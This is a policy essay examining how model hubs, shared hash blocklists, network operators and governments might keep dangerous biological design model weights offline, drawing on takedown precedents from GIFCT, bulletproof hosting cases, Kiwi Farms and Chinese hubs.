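A six-month delay is realistic, because a scientist may discover a dangerous capability only after long testing, or after somebody combines the model with a new method. It took 29 minutes for a user to report a video of a massacre to Facebook, even though any viewer could recognise what it showed. The enzyme model's users would see an ordinary scientific tool that works as described, and might never have a reason to report it.

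In other respects a model should be easier to suppress. The gunman recruited people to spread his video before he started filming, and news coverage then made others curious. Some people shared it to condemn it. A protein model has no comparable audience, and a hub's staff would have far fewer copies to find, so they would have time to examine each suspicious upload. If the hub had to remove files first and review them later, as YouTube did, losing access for a few days would do most researchers little harm.

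Rosen thinks reports about the Christchurch video may have prompted people to look for it, which is one more reason for a hub to remove a dangerous model before explaining why. But until the hub explains, researchers who already have the file won't know they should delete it. The hub could write to them privately if it had required accounts for downloads.

Existing crisis procedures would need a different trigger for model weights. GIFCT's protocol responds to footage of an attack. New Zealand's government process covers content with a "broad spread" that is likely to harm the people exposed to it, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *How NZ responds to online crises*. A dangerous model with only three downloads would not meet that definition, even though a takedown would be most useful at that stage. Model hubs would need a procedure that starts with an expert's warning, and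 they would have to decide in advance whose warning is enough to remove a file within the hour.

Model hubs could also practise by asking volunteers to upload altered copies of a harmless model and timing how long each hub takes to find them. The *Report of the Australian Taskforce to Combat Terrorist and Extreme Violent Material* (2019) recommended a similar exercise after the Christchurch attacks, in which a simulated crisis would check whether companies' tools and government procedures worked.

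## Could providers share a blocklist of dangerous model files?

Even if one hub quickly removed a dangerous model, someone could upload the same file to another hub, where staff would have no reason to suspect it. Social media companies have this problem with images and videos, and they deal with it by sharing lists of hashes, the short strings that identify files. Model hubs could do the same, and the largest one already computes the hashes it would need. A shared list would reliably catch exact copies, but it would miss altered ones because their hashes are different, and people alter models for ordinary reasons. Hubs would also need someone to decide which models belong on the list.

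### How companies share hashes today

The strictest lists cover child sexual abuse material. At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, a person views every image and video and grades its severity, and a separate team reviews the grading. The IWF then adds the files' hashes to a list that its member companies use to block uploads, according to its *All-time hash data*. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) keeps a similar database. American companies must report any such material they find to NCMEC, and some also contribute hashes, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

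When a user uploads a picture, the company computes its hash and looks for a match. Many companies use PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash that Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. PhotoDNA shrinks the picture to a standard size, discards the colour, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each square. A resized or slightly darker copy therefore produces nearly the same numbers.

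As with the Christchurch video, matching can't start until someone has found a first copy. Of the 514,831 images and videos of abuse that the IWF assessed in 2025, 317,101 were new to it. A list of dangerous weights would likewise miss a newly released model.

The database run by GIFCT, the industry's counter-terrorism forum, gives each company more discretion. When a member finds terrorist material that meets GIFCT's criteria, it adds a labelled hash of the material to the database. If another member's software matches a new upload to that hash, it flags the upload for a person to review under that company's own rules, so one member's entry never automatically removes anything from another member's site.

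GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists 39 members at the end of 2025, six more than a year earlier. The database held about 2.4 million hashes for roughly 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents, or about six hashes per item. Footage of some attacks needs far more hashes because people keep altering it. The Christchurch attack accounts for 90,772 hashes, and a filmed killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022 accounts for 119,764.

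StopNCII lets people add hashes of their own intimate images to a shared list. The Revenge Porn Helpline, part of the British charity SWGfL, launched it in 2021 for adults who fear that someone will share intimate images of them. The person chooses an image on their own phone or computer, and software there computes the hash and sends only the hash to the list. Participating companies, including Facebook and TikTok, look for matches among their users' posts and remove those that break their rules.

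### What would a list of model weights look like?

The simplest blocklist would use cryptographic hashes. Once experts had judged a model dangerous, the organisation keeping the list would compute a hash of each weights file and send it to the hubs. Each hub would compare the hash of every new upload with the list and hold any match for review. It would also check the files it already hosted against the list.

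Hugging Face could use a shared blocklist without much new technology. Its repositories locate each large file through a small pointer file that includes a SHA-256 hash of the contents, according to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*. The chance that two different files have the same SHA-256 hash is negligible, so a hub that matches files by hash would hardly ever mistake a harmless model for a listed one.

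Renaming a file does not change its hash. If Civitai had shared the hashes of the models it deleted in 2025, Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies at upload, even those that volunteers had renamed "Test model".

Wang and colleagues recommend sharing hashes or other identifiers of models that violate hubs' policies. They also recommend that hubs track copies on other sites and tell one another when they remove something. They want companies that run models for customers to screen each model before offering it, so that the list would also affect people who use a model online without downloading it.

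A cryptographic hash is much less useful once somebody changes the file. A text file containing only the digit 1 has a SHA-256 hash beginning 6b86b273. If the digit is 2, the hash begins d4735e3a. The rest of the hash changes just as completely, so a hub cannot tell from the two hashes that the files are nearly the same.

The same applies to the enzyme model's larger file. Suppose the weights fill one gigabyte and someone changes a single number from 0.137 to 0.138. The model will almost certainly propose the same enzymes as before, but its hash will no longer match the one on the list.

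Users mostly alter models for reasons unrelated to evasion. They compress a model by storing each number with fewer digits so that it runs on a cheaper computer, or convert it to a format their software can read. A laboratory might fine-tune the enzyme model on its own measurements. Each change produces a file with a new hash. The organisation keeping the list could make the most common converted versions and add their hashes, but different software can produce slightly different files, with different hashes.

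### Matching pieces of a file

Hugging Face also hashes smaller parts of files. In November 2024, it stored over 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) in a system that needed a complete new copy of a file after any change (Hugging Face, *From Files to Chunks*, 2024). Its newer system splits each upload into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and stores only the new ones (Hugging Face, *Deduplication*). Each chunk has its own hash, so the system can recognise content that two different files share.

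Hugging Face built this chunking system to save storage, but it could help with moderation too. The one-gigabyte enzyme model would have roughly 16,000 chunks. Changing one number would normally alter one chunk and leave the rest intact, so a hub that compared chunks would see that the upload was almost identical to a listed model.

The method also works when someone adds a description to the file or fine-tunes only some of the model's layers (the stages through which it processes data). It fails when fine-tuning changes numbers throughout the file. At two bytes per number, a chunk holds about 32,000 numbers. Even if fine-tuning left a random 99% of the numbers unchanged, the chance that a given chunk stayed intact would be 0.99^32,000, which is effectively zero. The method also fails on compressed models, because compression rewrites nearly every number.

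Chunks can also match when they shouldn't. The enzyme model may be a fine-tuned version of a harmless protein model, and the two may share whole layers. The hub would have to ignore the chunks from those layers, or it would flag the harmless model and every other model fine-tuned from it.

### Recognising a model's descendants

A hub can often find a descendant by reading its page. Uploaders have a good reason to name the model they started from, because other people need to know which software and add-ons will work with it. Uploaders named the base model for about 92% of the image models that Wang and colleagues collected. Reading pages would find most copies by honest scientists, but someone hiding a copy would leave the name out.

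The hub would then have to compare the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, while two models trained separately from random starting points have very different weights. Suppose four of the enzyme model's weights are 0.50, −1.20, 0.80 and 0.10. In a fine-tuned copy, the corresponding weights might be 0.51, −1.18, 0.79 and 0.12, an average difference of 0.015. An unrelated model with −0.90, 0.40, 0.20 and 1.10 would differ by 1.15 on average. A difference that large, averaged over millions of weights, is hard to mistake for the effect of fine-tuning.

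In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues developed statistical tests that compare two models' weights to check whether the models share an origin. Across all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight language models, they correctly identified every pair that did. Their simpler tests assume that the two models have the same design and that nobody has disguised the copy. Another test still works after some changes that leave a model's output the same, but 21 models are far too few to show how often it would raise a false alarm on a large hub.

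A model's behaviour can also reveal its origin. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models the same prompts and checked whether two models' answers agreed more often than those of unrelated models. They tested more than 600 models and found 80–90% of the descendants. Of the models they flagged, 5–10% were not descendants.

Those error rates would look much worse on a whole hub, where almost every model is unrelated to the one on the list. Imagine a hub with 3 million models, 20 of which are descendants of the enzyme model. Suppose a test finds 17 of the 20 but wrongly flags one unrelated model in 1,000. The hub's staff would get about 3,000 false alarms along with the 17 correct results. If they first narrowed the search to 5,000 models that process biological sequences, they would get about five false alarms, which one person could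 check in a day or two. (The numbers are invented, but a hub could easily narrow the search this way if uploaders described their models honestly.)

Both studies used language models, so someone would have to measure the error rates again for biological models. The tests also require different kinds of access. To compare weights, a hub needs the uploaded file in readable form and a copy of the listed model, or at least a detailed summary of its weights. Giving every hub a copy of a dangerous model would be reckless, so one secure laboratory would probably have to run the comparisons. A behaviour test needs only the listed model's recorded answers, but the hub must be able to run the suspicious model, which takes computing time and may require software that the uploader has not supplied.

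A LoRA needs separate treatment because it contains none of the base model's weights. To tell whether it was made for a blocklisted model, the hub would have to rely on the LoRA's page or load the two together to see whether they fit.

### Who would use the list?

A voluntary list covers only the companies that join and connect their systems to it. GIFCT names 23 companies and services that use its database or are connecting to it. They include MEGA, a file host that Megaupload's founder launched in 2013, so even a company with that history may cooperate. But MEGA encrypts its users' files, which must limit what it can compare with the database.

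GIFCT membership alone does not mean that a company checks uploads. Streamable, where a copy of the Buffalo attack video received millions of views, joined in 2024, according to GIFCT (2025). GitHub, which hosts some models, and the AI company Anthropic joined in 2025. None of the three is among the 23 names. X, which helped found GIFCT as Twitter, left in 2025 and said it would focus on its own safety work.

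A list for model weights would need fewer participants. If Hugging Face, ModelScope and a handful of other hubs checked uploads against it, the list would cover most of the places where an ordinary user looks for a model. It matters who runs the list, because a Chinese hub might be willing to block a model that poses a biological weapons risk but would probably refuse to take orders from an American company or the US government.

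### Who decides that a model is dangerous?

The organisations that run existing blocklists can largely rely on others to decide what belongs on them. The law defines child sexual abuse material, and a StopNCII user knows whether they agreed to share a picture. GIFCT's database originally covered only material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. But no law defines a dangerous biological design model, and experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous even after testing it.

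A shared blocklist would be easiest to use when a developer wants to withdraw its own model. If the university group discovered that the enzyme model could cause serious harm, it could compute the hash on its own computer and send the other hubs only the hash, not the model, much as a StopNCII user does with an image. Other scientists might still object, particularly if the licence lets them redistribute the model. But the developer's request would be good evidence of danger, since few researchers want to withdraw their own work.

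Deciding whether to list a model is harder when someone other than its developer raises the alarm and the developer disagrees. A hub's staff are unlikely to know enough biology to settle the dispute. A government may have the necessary laboratories and secret information, but it may also want a model removed for other reasons. American officials considered restricting Chinese models over copying and security flaws, so if they controlled the list, people would always suspect that a model had been listed for one of those reasons.

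A small international panel of biologists and security specialists seems the best option for deciding which files to block. Governments would supply evidence but not control the vote. The panel would need written criteria, such as how much more help than existing tools a model must give to be blocked. Because the panel would be slow, the hubs could let any one of a few named experts block a file for a week, and the block would then lapse unless the panel confirmed it.

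GIFCT has widened its criteria. In 2019 it added recordings that attackers make of their own violence, and after a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and links to listed material. GIFCT says the changes help members act against more kinds of terrorism and address a bias towards listing material from Islamist groups. Each addition is easy to defend, but the legal scholar Danielle Citron has warned of "censorship creep", in which a system for removing one kind of material gradually expands to others.

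A weights list could expand in the same way. A panel that starts with biological weapons could come under pressure to add hacking tools, then models that imitate celebrities, then models that reproduce copyrighted characters. The proposal by Wang and colleagues already covers any model that violates a hub's policy, including the many that infringe intellectual property. Hubs may well want to share hashes of those models too, but they should keep them on a separate list, because scientists would have good reason to distrust a biosecurity list that was also used to enforce copyright.

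### Correcting mistakes

If one company wrongly adds a file to a shared list, the others may remove it too. Evelyn Douek, another legal scholar, calls groups of platforms that make removal decisions together "content cartels". Both scholars criticise platforms for removing material without enough transparency or accountability, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platform convergence and the limits of technical solutions to counter online hate*. The same article describes GIFCT's response to livestreamed attacks as a clear improvement on what came before, so the criticism is mainly about oversight.

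GIFCT has been slow to build that oversight. It reported its first review of a sample of hashes in GIFCT (2022), five years after it was founded. Members can say whether they agree with an entry, but only about 2% of hashes had any feedback at the end of 2025, the same share as a year before. Members mostly agreed with the entries they commented on, which is mildly reassuring, but those entries may not be representative. In 2024 a working group led by terrorism researchers recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, which GIFCT planned to adopt during 2025, according to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

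GIFCT's members, not GIFCT itself, store the images and videos behind its hashes, each for as long as its own policy and privacy law allow. Once a member deletes an original, nobody can check whether the hash was right, so the member may delete the hash too. Tech Against Terrorism, a separate organisation with its own hash list, avoids this problem by keeping an archive of 53,990 verified files.

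Someone would also have to keep copies of the listed models, so that whoever heard an appeal could test whether a model was dangerous. That archive would be an obvious target for thieves because it would gather the files that everyone else had tried to delete. A government laboratory that already handles secret biological research might be the safest place for it, even if the government had no control over the list.

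GIFCT requires its members to let users appeal, but a user who wins at one company may still have the same content flagged by the same hash at another. The company that submitted the hash decides whether to remove it from the database. The developer of a model on the blocklist should instead be able to appeal to the panel, and a successful appeal should remove the entry for every hub at once.

The panel would have time to hear each case properly because the list would be tiny. Ten dangerous models might require a few hundred hashes, since developers often split large models into several files and publish them in more than one format. The panel would have to hold some of each hearing in private because the evidence would explain how to misuse the model. The developer should still be able to see that evidence, or at least name an independent biologist who can.

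The most likely technical mistake is listing the wrong file. A model usually comes with smaller files, such as a licence or a table of symbols, which thousands of harmless models also use. Adding the hash of one of these files to the blocklist would block uploads of those harmless models everywhere. The hubs could prevent this by checking each proposed hash against the files they already have and asking for an explanation if it appears in unrelated models.

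### Would the list advertise the files?

A public list of hashes would help attackers find dangerous models, even though a hash does not reveal what a model can do and cannot be used to rebuild its weights. An attacker could compare the list with the hashes of files that remain online. A match would show which model the experts considered dangerous and where to download it.

The public gateways to IPFS, a peer-to-peer storage network, share a blocklist. An IPFS file's address is based on a hash of its contents, so a plain list of forbidden addresses would be a set of working links. The blocklist therefore contains a hash of each address. When someone requests a file, the gateway hashes the requested address and refuses the request if the result is on the list. The file stays on the network, and people can still get it if they don't use a gateway that applies the list.

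Hashing the entries a second time stops people from reading the list as a directory, but someone could still hash the address of every protein model they knew about and look for a match. This weakness is minor for a list of hundreds of thousands of ordinary piracy complaints, but serious for a list of ten models chosen because they could help cause a catastrophe.

The hubs would do better to keep the list private, as GIFCT does. Only members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use GIFCT's database, and they must follow a code of conduct. Even so, the risk of a leak grows with the number of members. If each member had a 1% chance of leaking the list in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with ten members and 32% with 39.

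A central service could reduce that risk by keeping the list on its own server. A hub would send the hash of each new file and get back only a yes or no, and the service could investigate any member that sent an unusual number of queries. The hubs would lose little privacy, because most of the files they asked about would soon be public.

Refusing an upload would also reveal to the uploader that the file is on the list. The hub could instead hold the file for a general safety review, which would give an expert time to look at the account. An honest scientist would eventually deserve an explanation, which the hub could give privately, along with a request to delete any other copies.

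## Where can a file stay online when the major providers refuse it?

A shared blocklist affects only the companies that use it. Someone who wanted to keep a dangerous model online could rent a server from a company that ignores complaints, or use a lawful host in a country whose government won't help remove it. People could also share the file peer-to-peer or hand it over privately, without a hosting company.

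### How a bulletproof host works

A bulletproof host sells server space and promises to ignore complaints and legal requests. Its customers typically use the servers for spam, fake login pages or ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

*Platforms in Everything*, by Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, studies MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host that Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. Dutch investigators gave the researchers the company's records of orders, prices and payments since 2011.

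MaxiDed had no network of its own. Fourteen merchants picked out servers at ordinary hosting companies, and MaxiDed offered them under its own name, often stating which kinds of abuse were allowed on each one. It kept 20% of each sale. The servers came from 394 companies, most of which probably didn't know who was using their machines.

If one of those companies shut down a server after complaints, the customer lost the rest of the prepaid rent but could get another server elsewhere. But even in the category of abuse with the most shutdowns, 77% of servers ran to the end of the lease or longer. The researchers consider the word "bulletproof" misleading because MaxiDed's customers relied less on protection than on cheap replacements. Dedicated servers cost a median of $146 a month if abuse was allowed and $95 if it wasn't.

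The researchers also looked for a supplier whose refusal would have hurt MaxiDed. Fifteen hosting companies supplied half of the abuse-friendly servers it sold, but the merchants could have switched to hundreds of others. Two merchants offered 89% of those servers, but outsiders couldn't see who they were. When PayPal became difficult to use, MaxiDed turned increasingly to cryptocurrencies. Its clearest weakness was that it made only about $280,000 in seven years, before paying its staff, so slightly higher costs might have put it out of business.

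MaxiDed's owners also ran DepFile, a file-sharing site, on servers they got through MaxiDed and never paid for. DepFile made about $4.4 million, and its files included child sexual abuse material. A host that barely breaks even may therefore survive because it is useful to a more profitable business.

Higher prices would hardly trouble someone who wanted to keep only the enzyme model online. MaxiDed's median price for a small virtual server that allowed abuse was $35 a month. The person might not even need a bulletproof host, since hosting a protein model involves no attacks on anyone and would draw few complaints to an ordinary host. Bulletproof hosting would matter more to a well-known site that collected removed models.

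### Sanctions and new names

Western governments sanctioned several bulletproof hosts in 2025, freezing their assets and forbidding companies to do business with them. Some of the hosts had replacements ready.

| Host | Official action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Zservers | US, British and Australian sanctions, February 2025 | Dutch police seized 127 servers |
| Stark Industries | EU sanctions on its owners, May 2025 | The network moved to a new Dutch company; police seized over 800 servers a year later |
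| Aeza | US sanctions, July 2025 | It rebuilt with help from other firms, several of which governments sanctioned in November |
| Media Land | US, British and Australian sanctions, November 2025 | US prosecutors unsealed charges against three people and two companies in July 2026 |
| Virtualine | FBI seized its main web address, October 2026 | It posted a statement at a second address within hours |

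The United States, Britain and Australia accused Zservers of supporting the ransomware group LockBit, according to Associated Press (2025). Dutch police then seized its servers, as Security Affairs' *Dutch Police shut down bulletproof hosting provider Zservers and seized 127 servers* describes, so Zservers lost machines as well as business partners.

News of the EU's planned sanctions leaked nearly two weeks early, and Stark moved its network to the new Dutch company before they began, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Servers, Arrests 2 for Aiding Cyberattacks* (2026). GreyNoise, a firm that monitors attacks, saw the same malicious activity continue there almost unchanged, according to Tech Times' *Dutch FIOD Seizes 800 Servers of Bulletproof Hoster Powering Russian Cyberattacks* (2026). Although the sanctions hadn't closed the network, Dutch investigators were able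 to arrest two men in May 2026 and charge them with violating the sanctions. Customers then received a message that the data on their servers was gone for good.

The US Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* announced sanctions against Aeza. By November, officials were accusing the British company Hypercore and others of helping Aeza continue under new leadership, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes just made life harder for bulletproof hosting providers*.

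Media Land is based in St Petersburg, where American police can't arrest its managers. The United States offered up to $10 million for information on their links to foreign governments, according to the Justice Department's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*. The charges in that indictment are unproven.

In March 2026, the bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine began selling a plan under which it would move a customer's server to an unconnected shell company after an official request, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026). After the FBI seizure, Virtualine claimed it could return under a new name within a day. That claim may be partly a sales pitch, since only parts of a network linked to Virtualine were still reachable.

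Virtualine's published rules banned terrorism and child abuse material, yet it kept a forum online that traded in such material, despite warnings from police in three countries. A bulletproof host might refuse a model that could help make a biological weapon, because the attention would be bad for business, but its rules can't be relied on.

### What network operators can block

On the day of the Media Land sanctions, agencies from six countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Bulletproof Defense* (2025). It advises internet providers to keep a list of addresses that criminals use, block them as narrowly as possible and check the identity of new customers. Providers could also agree to block a bad network's malicious addresses for 90 days at a time until it removes the customers responsible.

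The agencies warn that blocking an entire network can cut off lawful sites that share it. The block may also not work for long, because a bulletproof host can get a new network number in two to five business days and move its addresses there.

The host still needs other networks to connect it to the internet. Zach Edwards, an analyst at the security firm Silent Push, told CyberScoop that Media Land would stay online until its network partners cut it off. One of the two partners was British, so the UK government, which had just sanctioned Media Land, also had authority over a company that kept it connected.

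This approach works best against servers used to attack people. CISA and its partners recommend looking for unusual traffic, and they define malicious activity as cybersecurity threats. A server that offers a protein model would look like any other download site, so somebody would have to tell the operators about it.

### When mainstream companies refused one site together

Kiwi Farms shows how much mainstream companies can do without a court order. Members of this forum harass people, including many who are transgender or disabled. In August 2022, a Canadian activist they had targeted started a campaign to make Cloudflare stop protecting the forum from cyberattacks. Cloudflare did so on September 3. Its Russian competitor DDoS-Guard took over but quit two days later. Other companies then stopped protecting the forum or withdrew a domain name, and several of the world's largest network carriers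 blocked traffic to it.

Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, measured the effect of Cloudflare's decision by comparing activity before and after it. They used 10.1 million public posts from 2013 to 2022, messages from the forum's Telegram channels, and estimates of visits to the forum's six main web addresses from July to December 2022.

The publicity first raised visits to the forum by about 50%. All the forum's addresses were down by September 18, and it returned on September 27. It went down again on October 23, when the carrier Zayo blocked it, and came back a week later. By the end of the year, posts, active users and visits had all fallen by about half.

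Vu and colleagues also report that about 87% of casual users left, compared with half of the core users. Those figures exaggerate the effect because, according to the paper's counts, they are shares of all the accounts that had posted since 2013, and many of those people must have lost interest years before. The fall in daily activity is better evidence of the effect.

The forum returned because its owner had a full copy of the content and the skill to put it back online. He built his own protection against attacks, moved the forum to a hosting company he had founded and arranged other carriers. The campaigners had mostly lost interest within weeks. Arresting him was probably not an option, since he publicly condemned some members' crimes. Vu and colleagues doubt that a series of court orders against providers would work better unless the authorities can also stop the person who runs the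 site. The companies reacted within hours or days, while each new court order could take months.

A provider with few competitors can do real damage by refusing a site, but it may hesitate for that reason. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek company, announced that it would revoke the security certificates for the forum's address on Tor, a network that hides the locations of sites and their visitors. It postponed the decision a day later because someone had pointed out that only one other company issued such certificates.

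Losing half its activity seriously harms a forum. It would matter less to someone seeking a file, who could wait out even the longest complete outage, which lasted eight days. A site that hosted the enzyme model would probably have a less determined owner than Kiwi Farms, but it would also be much easier to run, because a file can stay on a server without the constant maintenance a forum needs.

### Chinese hubs and mirrors

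DDoS-Guard's decision suggests that companies outside Western jurisdiction sometimes respond to pressure too. For model weights, the most important of these companies are in China.

ModelScope is a lawful business that works much like Hugging Face. People in mainland China generally can't reach Hugging Face directly, so many use ModelScope or a mirror of Hugging Face. Some mirrors fetch a file from the original site each time a user asks for it, so they lose the file when Hugging Face deletes it. Others store their own copies, which stay online until the mirror's operator removes them, so Hugging Face would also have to contact the mirrors.

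Chinese hubs routinely remove material because Chinese law requires websites to take down what the state prohibits, including much political content. Some uploaders of image models relied on this when they added sensitive phrases to discourage copying. A Chinese hub would almost certainly comply quickly if the Chinese government ordered it to delete a protein model, but a request from the US government has no legal force in China.

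After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios, with another exchange due by November. The United States could use that channel to warn China about dangerous weights, but Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe the warning and what to tell the hubs. The export controls that China proposed in October could let Beijing stop foreign downloads of some Chinese models, but the draft's threshold of two trillion parameters is far too high to cover a small biological model.

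### Does a shared danger make cooperation likelier?

Vu and colleagues point out that no international legal framework exists for taking down websites. Governments cooperate best on material that nearly all of them treat as criminal, such as images of child abuse, but even then they disagree about exactly what counts. Copyright has its own treaties, though enforcement depends more on civil law.

Biological weapons should be a promising subject for cooperation between China and the United States. Both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing such weapons. A pirated American film does China almost no harm, but an epidemic that began with an attack in America could reach China within days. A request to take down dangerous model weights would also cover only a few files.

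In other ways, copyright is easier to enforce. A studio can prove it owns a film without revealing anything dangerous, but American officials might have to show Chinese scientists what a model can do to prove that it is dangerous. Each government might worry that the other would keep a copy for its own laboratories. Studios also pay people to send removal requests every day, so hosts have routines for handling them. A warning about a biological model might come once in several years and reach an official who has never dealt with one.

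Washington and Beijing therefore seem more likely to cooperate in a clear emergency than on copyright, particularly if the model comes from neither country's leading companies. Cooperation seems less likely if experts disagree about the danger or the model is a Chinese company's flagship product. An agreement between the two governments also wouldn't cover Russia, where Media Land's infrastructure has served attackers since at least 2015, according to an analyst who spoke to CyberScoop.

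### Copies without a host

A file on a peer-to-peer network stays available as long as one person shares all of it, or several people share all the pieces between them. Popular files are therefore very hard to remove, while unpopular ones often disappear because everyone stops sharing them.

Suppose each person sharing the enzyme model is online on a random 10% of days, for long enough to send the whole file. With 50 such people, the chance that at least one is online on a given day is 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99%. With three people, it is only 27%, but someone who leaves the software running for a week has a 1 − 0.9^21, or 89%, chance of finding at least one of them online. Even a tiny group can therefore keep a file available to someone willing to wait, as long as its members keep sharing it. If the hub asked known users to delete their copies and stop sharing them, everyone in a small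 group might do so.

Private copies last longer, because a laboratory may keep a file on a disk for years without thinking about it. A stranger who wants the file has to find a holder and ask, which is risky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of holders would send the model to a stranger with a plausible story and 5% would report the request. If the stranger writes to 50 holders, there is a 39% chance that at least one sends the file and a 92% chance that at least one reports the request. Holders will only be that suspicious if they know the model is dangerous, so warning them privately could help even if many ignored a request to delete their copies. These obstacles would not stop an attacker who already worked in a laboratory that had the file.

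### What would each copy cost the person looking for it?

| Place | Effort | Trust in the copy | Risk of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful hub abroad | Low, if the file is listed under its usual name | Fairly high | The hub may keep account and download records, but may not share them |
| Bulletproof host | Higher; the site may move or be hard to find | Low | Police may seize the server or watch the site |
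| Peer-to-peer sharing | Depends on finding a link and on who is online | Depends on who published the link | Other participants can usually see a user's network address |
| Private copy | High for a stranger, very low for a colleague | Depends on the person | The holder may report the request |

A lawful hub abroad, such as ModelScope, would be by far the most convenient place for people to find a file, so persuading ModelScope to remove it would probably achieve more than pursuing several bulletproof hosts.

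An unofficial copy may have been tampered with. Some file formats for weights can hide code that runs when a user loads the model, which criminals could use to take over the user's computer. Someone could also alter the weights so that the model gives bad results. A user would notice this in an image model after a few pictures, but might need weeks of laboratory work to discover it in a protein model. A user could verify the file only if it was an exact copy and they knew the original's hash.

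People looking for a file also can't know who is watching. When police seized Virtualine's servers, they obtained information on more than 3,000 customers and began following it up, according to TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service*. Those customers rented servers and weren't visitors to the sites on them, and TechRadar notes that such hosts rarely ask for real names. Still, a seized server may hold records of who downloaded what.

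Police sometimes learn more by secretly running an illegal site for a while than by closing it at once. If the site hosted a dangerous biological model, they couldn't let visitors download the real weights. They could replace the file with a useless one and investigate whoever downloaded it, although some would be scientists who had missed the warning.

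## Why are biological design models harder to restrict than large language models?

Some biological design models are small enough to e-mail, and a university laboratory could retrain some of them even if every copy disappeared. Neither is true of a frontier language model such as Kimi K3. Most plans for restricting AI are designed for huge models that only a rich company could produce, so they work badly for small models that a university can train.

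### From seven megabytes to 1.56 terabytes

The table compares K3 with three well-known biological models whose sizes are public. Their inclusion doesn't imply that they are especially dangerous. ProteinMPNN takes the shape of a protein and proposes amino acid sequences that should fold into it. RoseTTAFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, was trained on the genomes of many species and works with DNA.

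| | ProteinMPNN | RoseTTAFold | Evo 2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.66 million | 130 million | 40 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Size of the weights | 6.7 megabytes | About 0.5 gigabytes | About 80 gigabytes | 1.56 terabytes |
| Download at 100 megabits a second | Half a second | 42 seconds | 1.8 hours | 35 hours |
| Operations used in training | Not published | At most 3.7 × 10^20 | Probably around 10^24 | Not published; around 10^26 is typical of frontier models |
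| Hardware to run it | A laptop | One graphics card | Data-centre graphics processors | About 20 data-centre graphics processors |
| Where it is hosted | GitHub, Hugging Face and other sites | The developers' university | Hugging Face | Hugging Face and cloud companies |

One ProteinMPNN file on Hugging Face is 6,681,301 bytes, or about four bytes per parameter, based on the parameter count on Hugging Face's page for a retrained version, *ProteinMPNN-noMHC*. The table's file sizes for RoseTTAFold and Evo 2 are estimates, calculated at four bytes per parameter for RoseTTAFold and two for Evo 2.

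The training figure for RoseTTAFold comes from *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023). The figures for Evo 2 and frontier language models are rougher and rely on Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which puts the largest biological training runs at about 10^24 operations and frontier AI training at about a hundred times that.

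K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters at each step, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, but a computer normally has to keep all 2.8 trillion in memory. That takes about 20 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

### Why a small file escapes notice

An internet provider can see how much data a customer moves, even when the data is encrypted. A company guarding unreleased weights can also watch for unusually large transfers. Downloading K3 would fill a 100-megabit-per-second connection for about 35 hours, which is easy to notice. An alarm set at 100 gigabytes a day would detect that download but miss all three biological models. An alarm sensitive enough to detect ProteinMPNN would also be triggered by a short video sent from a phone.

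Most e-mail services accept attachments several times the size of ProteinMPNN, so scientists can send it to each other without using a hub or file-sharing site. An e-mail company could in theory compare attachments with a blocklist, but it would have to scan millions of people's private messages to look for a handful of files.

Small weights also spread with the software that uses them. The ProteinMPNN file on Hugging Face is part of a larger folder of code that somebody uploaded, and GitCode, a Chinese code-sharing site, has a copy of the developers' repository. Anyone who copies such a folder may get the weights without thinking about them. A laboratory short of disk space might delete an unused 80-gigabyte model, but it would have little reason to delete a seven-megabyte one.

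Cloud companies have less control over small models, too. MacCarthy argued for a US ban partly because most users of a large model have to rent computing power. That is true of K3, but MurrellLab's *webports* includes a version of ProteinMPNN in a format designed for web browsers. NVIDIA offers both models as online services, and its *ipd / proteinmpnn* (2026) lists enzyme engineering among ProteinMPNN's uses. If NVIDIA refused to serve a customer it found suspicious, the customer could run ProteinMPNN on a laptop instead.

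A small file does make it easier for a hub to test whether an unlabelled upload behaves like a model on the blocklist, because the hub has to run the upload to find out. Running ProteinMPNN takes little computing power, while running K3 requires a roomful of expensive equipment.

### Training runs too small for a threshold

Governments have also tried to identify risky models by the amount of computation used to train them. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations (simple calculations such as an addition or multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump has since rescinded the order.

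A threshold based on training computation makes some sense for language models. More computation has generally made them more capable, and a frontier training run needs hundreds or thousands of advanced chips. GPT-4 reportedly cost $63 million to train. Few companies can spend that much, and a cloud firm that rents out the chips will notice a run of that size.

RoseTTAFold's developers trained it on eight V100s, which are older NVIDIA processors, for four weeks. Moulange and colleagues calculate that this took at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, about 1/270 of even the biological threshold. The developers would have looked to a cloud company like any other customer renting eight processors for a month.

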